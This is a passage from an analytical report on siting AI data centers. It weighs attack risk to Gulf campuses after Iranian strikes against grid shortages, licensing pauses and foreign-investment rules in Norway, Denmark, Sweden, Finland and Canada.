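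Later reports don't settle the matter. On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described a 1 GW cluster within a 5 GW campus, with the first 200 MW expected to operate in 2026. In early November, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services, according to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026). Al-Eqtisadiah's report said the project had reportedly stopped calling its first phase Stargate.

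### What dispersal would gain and cost

Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of destroying a single 5 GW campus. If the UAE instead built five separate 1 GW sites, each with an independent 10% chance of being destroyed, the expected loss would still be a tenth of the capacity. The chance of losing at least one site would rise to 41%, but the chance of losing all five would fall to 1 in 100,000. Dispersal therefore mostly protects against total loss, so it is worth more to a government that needs some computing to keep running than to an investor who cares only about the average loss.

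The risks to separate sites wouldn't be fully independent. Iran hit Amazon sites in two countries within days, and could fire at five places in the UAE on the same night. Each site would also need its own interceptors and jammers. If the UAE had a fixed supply of these, it would have to choose between weak protection at every site and good protection at a few.

The original campus's size already gave it some protection. A square of 10 square miles is about 5 km across, so a single drone could damage only a small part of it. The bigger danger is to equipment that the buildings share, such as a main substation, a gas supply or a fiber route. Separate sites avoid this danger only if they do not share such equipment.

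Duplicating the power supply is expensive. If the data centers run on 500 MW generating units and every site must be able to lose one without shutting down, a 5 GW campus needs 11 units, including one spare. Five 1 GW sites need three units each, including a spare, or 15 in total. The four extra units add 2 GW, which would cost about $7 billion at the older Epoch AI estimate of $3.5 billion for a gas plant able to run 1 GW. Linking the sites through the national grid would let them share spare units and save much of that money, but they would then depend on transmission lines that Iran could hit.

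Spreading computing across several sites would slow most inference only slightly. Abu Dhabi city is about 200 km from Fujairah on the east coast, which adds around 2 milliseconds to a round trip. Large training runs would be affected more because they would need very fast links between sites. A company could keep each run inside one site, but then no single run could use the full 5 GW. The UAE would also have more copies of the model weights to guard.

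One drawback of the mountains is that the ranges Reuters mentioned, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi city is. Rock would stop most drones, but some cooling equipment and power lines would still have to be outside it. Underground data centers cost more than $2,000 per square foot to build in the United States, according to Semafor. At that rate, a million square feet would cost over $2 billion, about as much as leaving a 1 GW campus idle for four months.

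Spreading sites across several countries would protect better against a regional war, as Amazon's losses best show. G42 already does this to some extent, with four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE. But some laws require data to stay in the country. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* suggested that governments may have to change those laws to allow backups abroad. A state that wants its own AI capacity for political reasons may not accept that.

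### Who paused and who continued

The clearest withdrawal came from Pure Data Centre Group (Pure DC), a developer that also has a campus in Finland. Its chief executive, Gary Wojtaszek, told CNBC that the company had temporarily paused investment decisions in the Middle East. His on-the-record statement is good evidence of a security-driven delay, but he didn't name a site that Pure DC had given up, and the company may still build where it had planned to.

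The larger companies mostly continued.

| Company | Position since the attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Replacing damaged infrastructure. Plans up to 50 MW in its first Saudi AI zone by 2028 | Haranas, Al-Eqtisadiah |
| Microsoft | Declined to comment to CNBC. Later confirmed that its data center region in eastern Saudi Arabia would open in November 2026 | The Next Web, Al-Eqtisadiah |
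| OpenAI | Continuing in Abu Dhabi, with new agreements in November | Lee |
| Khazna, G42's data center developer | First 200 MW in Abu Dhabi due in the last quarter of 2026 | Al-Eqtisadiah |
| Humain, the Saudi state-backed AI company | Planning more than 6 GW and seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors | Al-Eqtisadiah |
| Brookfield | $20 billion data center partnership in Qatar going ahead | CSIS |

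Amazon told customers to leave its damaged regions while it planned new capacity in Saudi Arabia. These decisions may be consistent, because customers needed a working service that week and Amazon was planning for 2028. But the planned 50 MW is only 5% of a 1 GW campus. Losing a site that small would do a company much less harm, so we can infer little from Amazon's commitment about whether it would put a frontier training campus in Saudi Arabia.

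OpenAI paused its Stargate project in the United Kingdom because industrial electricity there costs more than four times as much as in the United States, according to The Next Web. It did not pause its project in the UAE, where power is cheaper than in the UK, after Iran named the project as a target. In these two cases, expensive power did more to stop a project than a military threat did.

The cases aren't fully comparable. The Abu Dhabi site was further along, with its first buildings under construction, and Gulf money is hard for an AI company to give up. Lee reported that regional funds were discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. MGX raised $49 billion in July for one of the largest AI investment funds so far, and state-backed investors from the region also back Anthropic and SpaceX. If OpenAI left Abu Dhabi, it could therefore lose Gulf investment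 as well as the site.

### Whether the region is still attractive

Several observers expect little lasting change. Mark Whyte of the consultancy Control Risks told Tom's Hardware that the company had seen no slowdown and that work had increased. *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) quotes a speaker at a June forum who said that major companies "aren't going to walk away." Khazna reported no drop in customer demand. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, judged in its *Iran and the Middle East* that the incentives behind the Gulf's construction program remained for now.

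Others expect higher costs and fewer foreign customers. Aalok Mehta of CSIS said the war had "shattered the illusion of long-term stability in the Gulf" and would make future data centers slower and more expensive to build. War insurance was already far more expensive by April. The law firm BCLP has seen investment decisions take longer. Mayank Maheshwari, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks large cloud companies could move projects to Southeast Asia, Japan or Australia, though new American chip rules have since made parts of Southeast Asia less convenient.

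The two groups are partly measuring different things. Current activity mostly reflects contracts signed before the war, and a half-finished campus is expensive to abandon. Decisions about the next campus would show a change in confidence sooner but are harder to see from outside. Some of the optimists also earn money from Gulf projects. The forecasts of a move to Asia don't yet include an example of a project that moved.

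An adviser at FTI Capital Advisors said that local investors were undeterred, while foreign ones were divided between carrying on and waiting. Gulf states can pay for the buildings and power plants themselves, but Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the region's huge projects could end up as expensive buildings with no servers.

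Brookings made the more basic objection that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a data center's physical safety. The UAE could promise to keep chips from China because it controls its own companies and borders, but it does not control Iran, and better terms with Washington would not change that. The United States could help defend the campus, but Brookings worried that relying on the Gulf for AI computing might force Washington to take on new security commitments there, much as its reliance on Taiwan's chip factories ties it to Taiwan's defense. Taxpayers would then pay part of the cost of a site that private companies chose.

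Defenders of the campus can reply that no site is perfectly safe and that a few years of extra computing may be worth some risk. That argument is reasonable for a company that can absorb the loss, but weaker for a government that would need the computing most during a war, when an attack is also most likely.

Brookings asked which kinds of work belong in which countries, and on what conditions. It did not conclude that frontier data centers should stay out of the Gulf. A company could serve regional users from Abu Dhabi and keep its largest training runs in the United States, so that an attack would interrupt a service without delaying the next model. That split would fit the purpose the Commerce Department gave for the campus in 2025. It would protect less against theft, since the weights of the models in use would still be in Abu Dhabi.

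## The Nordic countries and Canada: cheap northern power

The Nordic countries and Canada offer AI developers cheap power in places that Iran has not bombed. Both were among the preferred destinations in Qu and colleagues' model. They are American allies, and US rules impose no country-based license requirement on chips sent there. In 2026 the main obstacle was getting a grid connection, because so many developers wanted the same power.

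### Why power is cheap in Narvik

In July 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a data center near Narvik, a port inside the Arctic Circle. The British cloud company Nscale would build the data center and own it jointly with Aker, a Norwegian industrial investor. The first phase would need 230 MW, and the partners hoped to add another 290 MW. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described the site as having "abundant hydropower, low-cost energy, cool climate, and mature industrial base." It did not mention attack or theft, and it discussed sovereignty only in terms of giving European countries access to computing power.

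The low price comes from plenty of water, few people and few power lines. Northern Norway is a single price zone. In a normal year its power plants, most of them hydroelectric, produce about 28 TWh and its consumers use about 20 TWh, according to Statnett's *NVE ber om informasjon om utredninger av forsyningssikkerhet i Nord-Norge* (2026), a letter from Norway's national grid operator to the energy regulator. The surplus of 8 TWh averages about 900 MW and has to leave the region over a few long lines. When those lines are full, producers compete for local buyers and the price drops below that farther south. With enough lines, power would flow south until the prices were nearly equal.

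Large data centers can end the discount by using up the surplus. At full load, the first phase at Narvik would use 2 TWh a year, a quarter of the 8 TWh surplus, and the full 520 MW would use 4.6 TWh. Statnett has already reserved capacity across northern Norway for new users that would consume about 16 TWh. If they all arrive and nobody builds new power plants, the surplus becomes a deficit of about the same size. In Statnett's simulations, average prices in the north then rise well above those in Sweden and the rest of Norway. Statnett expects higher prices to deter some of the new users first, so the deficit may never get that large. Still, a developer that wants cheap power in Narvik for 20 years should fix the price in a contract.

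Even with a large discount on power, a short delay can cancel a year's savings. If power in Narvik cost $40 per MWh less than at another site, the first phase would save $81 million a year. Idle chips at a campus of that size would cost about $115 million a month, or about $81 million in three weeks.

The shortage of lines that keeps the price low also makes the supply easier to cut. Power now flows south from the Narvik area about 80% of the time. Statnett expects it to flow north about 80% of the time in 2030, mainly because two new users, the Melkøya gas plant and a data center in Narvik, will together need 580 MW. The letter does not name Nscale, but the data center is probably the Stargate site, because Melkøya needs about 350 MW, which leaves 230 MW for the data center. Within a few years, the northernmost part of the country will depend most of the time on distant power carried by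 only two lines.

When a line fails, automatic systems can disconnect some users to keep the power on for everyone else. Statnett's *Tilknytningsplikt nord for Svartisen* (2026), another letter to the regulator, describes work to set up such systems for customers that already hold reservations. A data center would be a sensible user to disconnect, since stopping a training run doesn't leave anyone without heat. A company that builds in Narvik therefore needs backup power for faults hundreds of kilometers away, whether caused by storms or sabotage.

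### How Microsoft replaced OpenAI

OpenAI expected to take about half of the first phase but never signed a lease with Nscale. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent more than 30,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips at the site, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

In October 2025, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. According to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that renting the Norwegian capacity through Microsoft made more financial sense because it fell under that contract. If OpenAI had to spend the money at Microsoft anyway, a separate lease with Nscale would have been an additional cost.

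OpenAI also told ITPro that it was going ahead with its plans in Norway (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*), so it gave up a contract but kept the location. Nobody involved mentioned attack, espionage or Norwegian law, so the change of tenant does not count as security-driven. The change also added one more company whose employees may need access to the site.

A week earlier, OpenAI had paused Stargate UK, a similar plan to rent Nvidia chips from Nscale. It blamed energy prices and regulation, and said it would resume under the right conditions. OpenAI declined to tell ITPro whether the same concerns applied in Norway. Power prices are a poor explanation for Narvik, where they are much lower than in Britain. OpenAI gave no security reason in the British case either. Google was reportedly going to rent the London capacity, so it evidently found the site acceptable at British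 prices.

### Norway runs out of grid capacity

By November 2026, data centers in Norway were using 800 MW and had reserved another 4,200 MW. Developers had formally applied for 9,100 MW more and asked informally about a further 18,000 MW. Tveitdal (2026), in *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*, compared these Statnett figures, which total 32,100 MW, with the country's peak demand of just over 25,000 MW. Most of the informal requests will probably not lead to data centers, but the capacity already in use or reserved alone equals a fifth of the peak.

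The Norwegian government changed its policy quickly. In August, the digitalization minister, Karianne Tung, still rejected a licensing system for data centers, saying it would add bureaucracy and weaken investment, according to Tu.no's *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (2026). Torgeir Micaelsen replaced Tung in September. On November 9, the ministry announced in Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge* (2026) that it intended to introduce licensing.

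Statnett stopped reserving grid capacity for new data centers the same day, and the pause will end by August 1, 2027. It also covers new applications for technical approval and pending applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid (Enerdata, *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway*, 2026). Of the 24 existing reservations in the period up to August 1, only six can proceed as normal (Sævold, *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen*, 2026).

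*Nordic countries are rethinking how data centres get power* (Pedersen, 2026) described two other pauses that had been under discussion until then. The Socialist Left Party proposed halting construction, and Tekna, an association of technology and science professionals, proposed to stop allocating electricity. Statnett's pause is closer to Tekna's proposal, because a company that already has its connection can keep building.

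Officials gave reasons related to electricity. Energy Minister Terje Aasland said it was no longer "desirable or possible" to meet demand from every data center proposed in Norway, according to Norway's News in English's *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (2026). Teige's *Norway's Grid Hits Pause* (2026) reported that Statnett wanted to keep the grid stable while it worked on new technical requirements.

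Licensing could later bring security conditions as well. In *Norge trenger datasentre*, the governing Labour Party (Arbeiderpartiet) says licensing should favor data centers that contribute to digital security and emergency preparedness. Most of the specific measures it lists concern access to power and who pays for the grid, though it would also consider state ownership of especially useful projects. The government plans to present its definition of a socially useful data center in autumn 2027. Micaelsen gave health records and tax services as clear examples of useful purposes, and cryptocurrency mining as a clear example of one that is not. A campus that trains models for an American company lies somewhere in between.

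The Icelandic company atNorth had already dropped two projects in southeastern Norway and given up the power reserved for them because the wait for power had become too long. *Dropper flere datasenterplaner i Norge* (Sævold, 2026) reported the decision three days after the pause began.

### When the grid also has to supply the military

A regional limit applied to Narvik seven months before the national pause. On April 22, 2026, Statnett stopped making new reservations of grid capacity for industrial users of more than 5 MW north of Svartisen, a glacier near the Arctic Circle (Statnett, *Setter reservasjon av nettkapasitet for fremtidig industriforbruk nord for Svartisen på hold*, 2026). Customers that already had reservations kept them.

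Statnett justified the hold with "forsyningssikkerhet," or security of supply. The term can mislead because it mainly means having enough electricity and being able to deliver it. Statnett listed mostly technical causes, including long outages in 2025, fast growth among small users, and a delayed device for controlling power flow on the line to Finland. In one modeled winter scenario, with demand more than 1,400 MW above today's, some users had to be cut off 7% to 8% of the time.

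But Statnett also told the regulator that the north has a particular need for robust power because it is a center of Norwegian and allied defense activity. On the advice of the security authorities, it now plans the grid for events at the upper end of the "conflict spectrum," which would include war. A large data center would compete with military bases and other essential users for the same two lines.

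This is the clearest Nordic case of military concerns affecting access to power, but it is weak evidence of a security-driven change. Statnett mentioned defense as context but did not list it as a cause, and the hold would probably have happened without defense concerns. The hold also protects the region's power supply rather than the data center.

### Denmark and Sweden

Denmark has restricted grid access for similar reasons. Its grid operator, Energinet, temporarily paused new connections in spring 2026, according to Datacenter Forum's *Energinet Denmark puts temporary pause on new grid connections* (2026). *Mulighed for midlertidigt at sætte nettilslutninger i bero*, a note by the Danish Energy Agency (Energistyrelsen), explained that the grid companies wanted a pause because requests had put heavy pressure on the transmission grid, and they needed time to count the remaining capacity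 and write objective rules for who should go first. Denmark has since passed a law that allows such priorities. Tveitdal reported that Danish law also defines a socially useful data center, and that Norway may copy the approach.

A priority law can help or hurt an AI campus, depending on which projects qualify for priority. A developer in a first-come, first-served queue can estimate its wait from its position, but under a priority system, a hospital's data center that applies later may go ahead of it. The developer then has less reason to wait for a safer site, because it can't be sure when the power will come.

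Sweden has a power surplus in the north, much like Norway's, and high demand in the south. Statnett expects that most of the extra electricity northern Norway needs would have to come from northern Sweden. New lines would require Swedish agreement, and Swedish consumers and data centers may want that power themselves. Sweden raised data centers' electricity costs in July 2023 by ending their reduced energy tax. Even so, Brookfield announced a plan in 2025 to invest up to 95 billion kronor in a 750 MW AI campus at Strängnäs, west of Stockholm.

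### Large Finnish projects near Russia

Several of Finland's largest data center projects are close to its border with Russia, which is more than 1,300 km long. The distances in this table are approximate.

| Site | Developer | Size or cost | Distance to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lappeenranta | Nebius | About a third of the output of the Loviisa nuclear plant | 30 km |
| Kajaani | Google | Part of a €13 billion plan | 110 km |
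| Muhos | Google | Part of the same plan | 170 km |
| Seinäjoki | Pure DC | 550 MW, €7.5 billion | 350 km |

The first three are closer to Russia than Abu Dhabi city is to Iran, but that does not make them as dangerous. Russia has not attacked a Finnish data center, and because Finland joined NATO in 2023, an attack on one could lead to war with the whole alliance. Iran had less to lose by striking the UAE because the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran.

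Under the break-even rule, a site farther west that opened one month later would be worth the wait only if it cut the chance of losing the campus over five years by about 1.7 percentage points. A developer would build near the border if it considered a Russian attack very unlikely, but might not if it expected a European war within the decade. Such a war could also put western Finland in range.

Google's plan is its largest single investment in Europe. It combines data centers in four municipalities with nuclear power, wind farms and batteries, according to All Things Nordic's *Google's €13 Billion Finland Bet* (2026). Environmental law has caused the first known setback. On October 6, 2026, the Finnish permit authority, Lupa- ja valvontavirasto (2026), told the developer, Tuike Finland, to stop preparing the land at Muhos and Kajaani by October 23. The authority wanted the environmental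 assessments finished first.

In the newspaper column *Suomi tarjoaa datakeskuksille sitä mitä ne haluavat*, Leikas (2026) responded to a Google manager who had seemed to dismiss concerns about following the law. Leikas argued that enforcing the rules is part of the stability that draws companies to Finland. This is a fair point about host-state risk, because a government that applies its laws to Google is less likely to seize a campus arbitrarily, even if enforcement delays the developer by some months.

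Pure DC's project at Seinäjoki shows the value of a prepared site. By July 2026 it had a building permit, guaranteed grid capacity and a working substation, according to ServerNews' *В обход FLAPD* (2026). The first phase will provide 110 MW for €1.5 billion, and Microsoft is reportedly among the first customers. The article also cites a survey in which 67% of European data center operators named access to electricity as their main problem over the next three years.

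Pure DC had also paused investment decisions in the Middle East after the Iranian attacks, but it has not said that it moved money from the Gulf to Finland. ServerNews still listed Abu Dhabi among Pure DC's active projects. The company must have chosen the Finnish site before the attacks, because the site had a finished substation only four months after the first one.

Damage to undersea cables is a more immediate worry than missiles. Ships damaged several power and data cables in the Baltic Sea in late 2024, and many people suspected Russia, but ServerNews has reported that Finnish intelligence doubts the damage was sabotage. The number of other routes matters more to a customer in Frankfurt than the cause of the damage.

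### Supo's warning about local permits

Supo, Finland's security and intelligence service, is more worried about who uses the data centers. It warned in June 2026 that authoritarian states may use them as tools, according to a summary by the public broadcaster Yle in Ground News' *Finnish spy agency warns of hidden security threats from data centres* (2026).

Finnish municipalities handle the building permits. Supo was concerned that they looked at the size of the investment and the expected income rather than at security, according to Monavista's Russian-language summary of the Yle report. This is likely, because a town gets the tax revenue and the jobs, while the harm from a foreign intelligence operation would fall on the whole country. Few towns employ anyone who could recognize a front company.

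Supo listed several dangers:

- someone could gain access to the data
- the operator could break export rules on advanced chips
- a foreign state could use the computing power or the infrastructure for its own purposes
- a town could come to depend on the data center for heat

Nordic data centers often send their waste heat to a municipal heating network, as Pure DC plans to do in Seinäjoki. If a town closes its old boilers and relies on this heat, it can't easily shut down a suspicious data center in winter. This gives the operator leverage over the authorities, whereas the concern in the Gulf was the host state's leverage over the operator.

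Supo wants municipalities to consult it before they approve foreign data centers and is particularly worried about Russia and China, according to BlackSeaNews' *Разведка Финляндии требует согласовывать строительство IТ-объектов с силовиками из-за угроз РФ*. Supo's representative, Veli-Pekka Kivimäki, declined to say which projects caused the most concern, so the warning is an expert judgment with no public case to support it.

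Yle itself picked out some prominent projects, including Nebius's campus at Lappeenranta and the data centers under construction in Kouvola and Lahti where TikTok rents space. Nebius is a Dutch company, the former parent of the Russian internet firm Yandex, and sold its Russian business in 2024. TikTok's owner is Chinese. Neither Yle's list nor Supo's warning is evidence that these companies have done anything wrong.

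At least one city says it considers security. The City of Rauma's *Rauma Seeks Long-Term Benefits from Data Centres* described data centers as critical infrastructure and named security among the goals of the city's reviews. It is hard to tell from a public statement how much weight the city gives security when a large taxpayer applies.

### Finland's planned approval law

Finland requires no general permit to set up a data center. *Hallitus ajaa datakeskushankkeita valvottaviksi* (Uusitalo, 2026) describes a government draft that would require foreign investors to get approval for such projects. The law would take effect around mid-2027, according to the Yle report.

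The draft would close a gap in the review of data center investments. Authorities now have little power to review a foreign company that leases land or rents finished capacity instead of buying an existing Finnish business. CFIUS has a similar gap in the United States. A company registered in the Netherlands can have owners anywhere, and the Finnish draft would also avoid sorting investors by their apparent home country, as Demokraatti's *Eteläranta varoittaa* (2026) reported.

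Business groups object that the draft law defines foreign investors too broadly and that the paperwork would drive investment away. As with CFIUS, a review adds little delay if the developer can wait for it and for a grid connection at the same time. It could add more if the authorities will examine only a complete plan with named tenants. Another problem is that a company that expects trouble with a review has a reason to sign its lease in the year before the law takes effect.

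Other Finnish plans would make building faster. A report delivered to Foreign Minister Elina Valtonen on November 30, 2026 recommended preparing 50 sites that the country could lease to data centers, in order to shorten permitting and reduce environmental harm, according to Demokraatti's *Tuore tekoälyraportti kehottaa Suomea valmistelemaan 50 aluetta datakeskushankkeille* (2026). Valtonen had asked for a study of AI's effects on foreign and security policy, but quicker permitting was one of its prominent proposals. Faster permitting can be compatible with security, because officials who choose the 50 sites can keep them away from military areas and exposed power lines before any developer asks.

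An earlier national roadmap, delivered by businessman Veli-Matti Mattila in November 2025, covered security along with the economy, the environment and the power system, according to Baltic News' *Finland sets out measures to attract data centres with high value added*. According to Metsähallitus' *Roadmap for Finnish data centres*, data centers would be expected to register with an authority and help provide electricity and flexibility. Supo could at least use such a register to see who operates the sites.

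Two smaller Finnish cases come closer to security affecting a project. According to the headline of a DCD report carried by BeBeez, plans for a Finnish data center were scrapped after suspected Russian ties. Security may have been the reason, but the wording does not establish that or who made the decision. In January 2026, Yle reported that the British company Compute Nordic would accept only customers from NATO countries at its planned data centers in Mikkeli (Ground News, *A Data Center Is Coming to Mikkeli*, 2026). This rule was part of the announced plan, so it does not count as a change, and it probably also helps with marketing.

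### Power limits and security limits

Nordic governments often discuss electricity, sovereignty and security together, but most of the measures that can stop a project are about electricity.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Norway: hold on large reservations north of Svartisen | In force since April 2026 | Power, with defense as part of the context |
| Norway: national pause on new data center reservations | In force until August 2027 at the latest | Power |
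| Norway: data center licensing | Planned for autumn 2027 | Power and public benefit |
| Denmark: priorities for grid connections | Law passed | Power |
| Sweden: end of the reduced energy tax | In force since 2023 | Power and tax policy |
| Finland: order to stop work at Muhos and Kajaani | Issued in October 2026 | Environment |
| Finland: approval of foreign investors | Draft | Security |

Only one measure in the table has security as its main purpose, and it is still a draft. If a Norwegian project stalls in 2027, the most likely reason will be a lack of power, even if a minister publicly cites preparedness.

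### Canadian provinces ration power

Canada's provinces control most decisions about electricity, and they ration it in different ways. Alberta has a competitive power market and plenty of natural gas. In June 2025, its grid operator capped new connections for large users at a combined 1,200 MW until 2028. Data center developers had asked for more than 16,000 MW, above the province's record demand of about 12,400 MW.

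The pipeline company Pembina and its partner Kineticor received 907 MW of the 1,200 MW of grid capacity for Greenlight, a project in an industrial area near Edmonton. They plan to build gas-fired power plants there totaling up to 1.8 GW. The allocation would let a data center draw from the grid before the plants are ready. The site appeals to the developers because it has gas, pipelines and a place in the grid queue.

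Wonder Valley, farther northwest, would avoid the cap by staying off the grid. The investor Kevin O'Leary announced it in December 2024 as a 7.5 GW campus that would run mainly on local gas, starting with 1.4 GW. The pitch to technology companies was low-cost power. In January 2025, the nearby Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation objected that nobody had properly consulted it about its treaty rights and water. As in Finland, the first serious obstacle was local and legal, and unrelated to attack or espionage.

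British Columbia and Quebec rely on hydropower and ration it more directly. In October 2025, British Columbia's government announced that companies would compete every two years for 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centers. An American company that wanted a 1 GW campus there would need all the AI power from more than three rounds. In Quebec, projects that need 5 MW or more have required the energy minister's approval since 2023. These limits favor small sites, which would make Canadian computing more dispersed, though because of limited power supply rather than security.

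In May 2025, the telecommunications company Bell announced a network of hydropowered AI data centers in British Columbia. It planned up to 500 MW across six sites, beginning with 7 MW in Kamloops. Bell advertised clean power and sovereign computing, meaning Canadian organizations could run AI in Canada on a Canadian company's infrastructure. Bell serves Canadian customers and already had fiber in the province, so it would probably have built in Canada anyway. It used sovereignty to appeal to customers, which doesn't explain why it chose Kamloops.

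### Canadian computing and American law

The federal government has put money behind the same idea. Its Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, announced in December 2024, provides C$2 billion in three parts:

- up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers
- up to C$700 million to encourage private data centers
- up to C$300 million to help smaller companies and researchers pay for computing

At about US$41 billion per gigawatt, the whole amount would buy roughly 35 MW. The strategy can give Canadian researchers and government departments their own supply of computing, but it can't compete with Stargate. It still influences location, because projects have to provide computing in Canada to serve its purpose. Economic policy is at least as strong a motive as security, so not every subsidized site should be counted as a security decision.

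Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. An American court could therefore order Microsoft or Amazon to hand over data from a server it owns in Toronto. Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees government administration, acknowledged in a white paper on cloud computing that Canada would not have full sovereignty over data held by a provider subject to foreign law.

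The law is narrower than some critics suggest, because American investigators generally need a warrant or another legal order, and companies can challenge some demands. Encryption protects stored files well but is less useful for AI, because most systems have to decrypt data to process it. Encryption also would not help against an American order to stop service, for instance under sanctions.

Canadian ownership reduces the exposure but is hard to extend to everything a data center needs. The federal government promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, a Toronto AI company, to buy computing in Canada, but Cohere's partner for the data center was the American company CoreWeave. Bell used chips from Groq, also American, at its first site, in Kamloops. The chips already installed there don't give a US court access to the data on them, but the US government could restrict replacements and software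 updates.

Some American states also depend on Canadian electricity. In March 2025, during a trade dispute, Ontario put a 25% surcharge on electricity exports to three of them and suspended it a day later. A US company with a campus in Canada would be far safer from missiles than one in Abu Dhabi, but a dispute between governments could still affect its power supply. It would have more legal protection than in most countries, and a province that wants investment has good reason not to use electricity as leverage. The company would still be wise to ask for a long-term power contract, as it would in Narvik.
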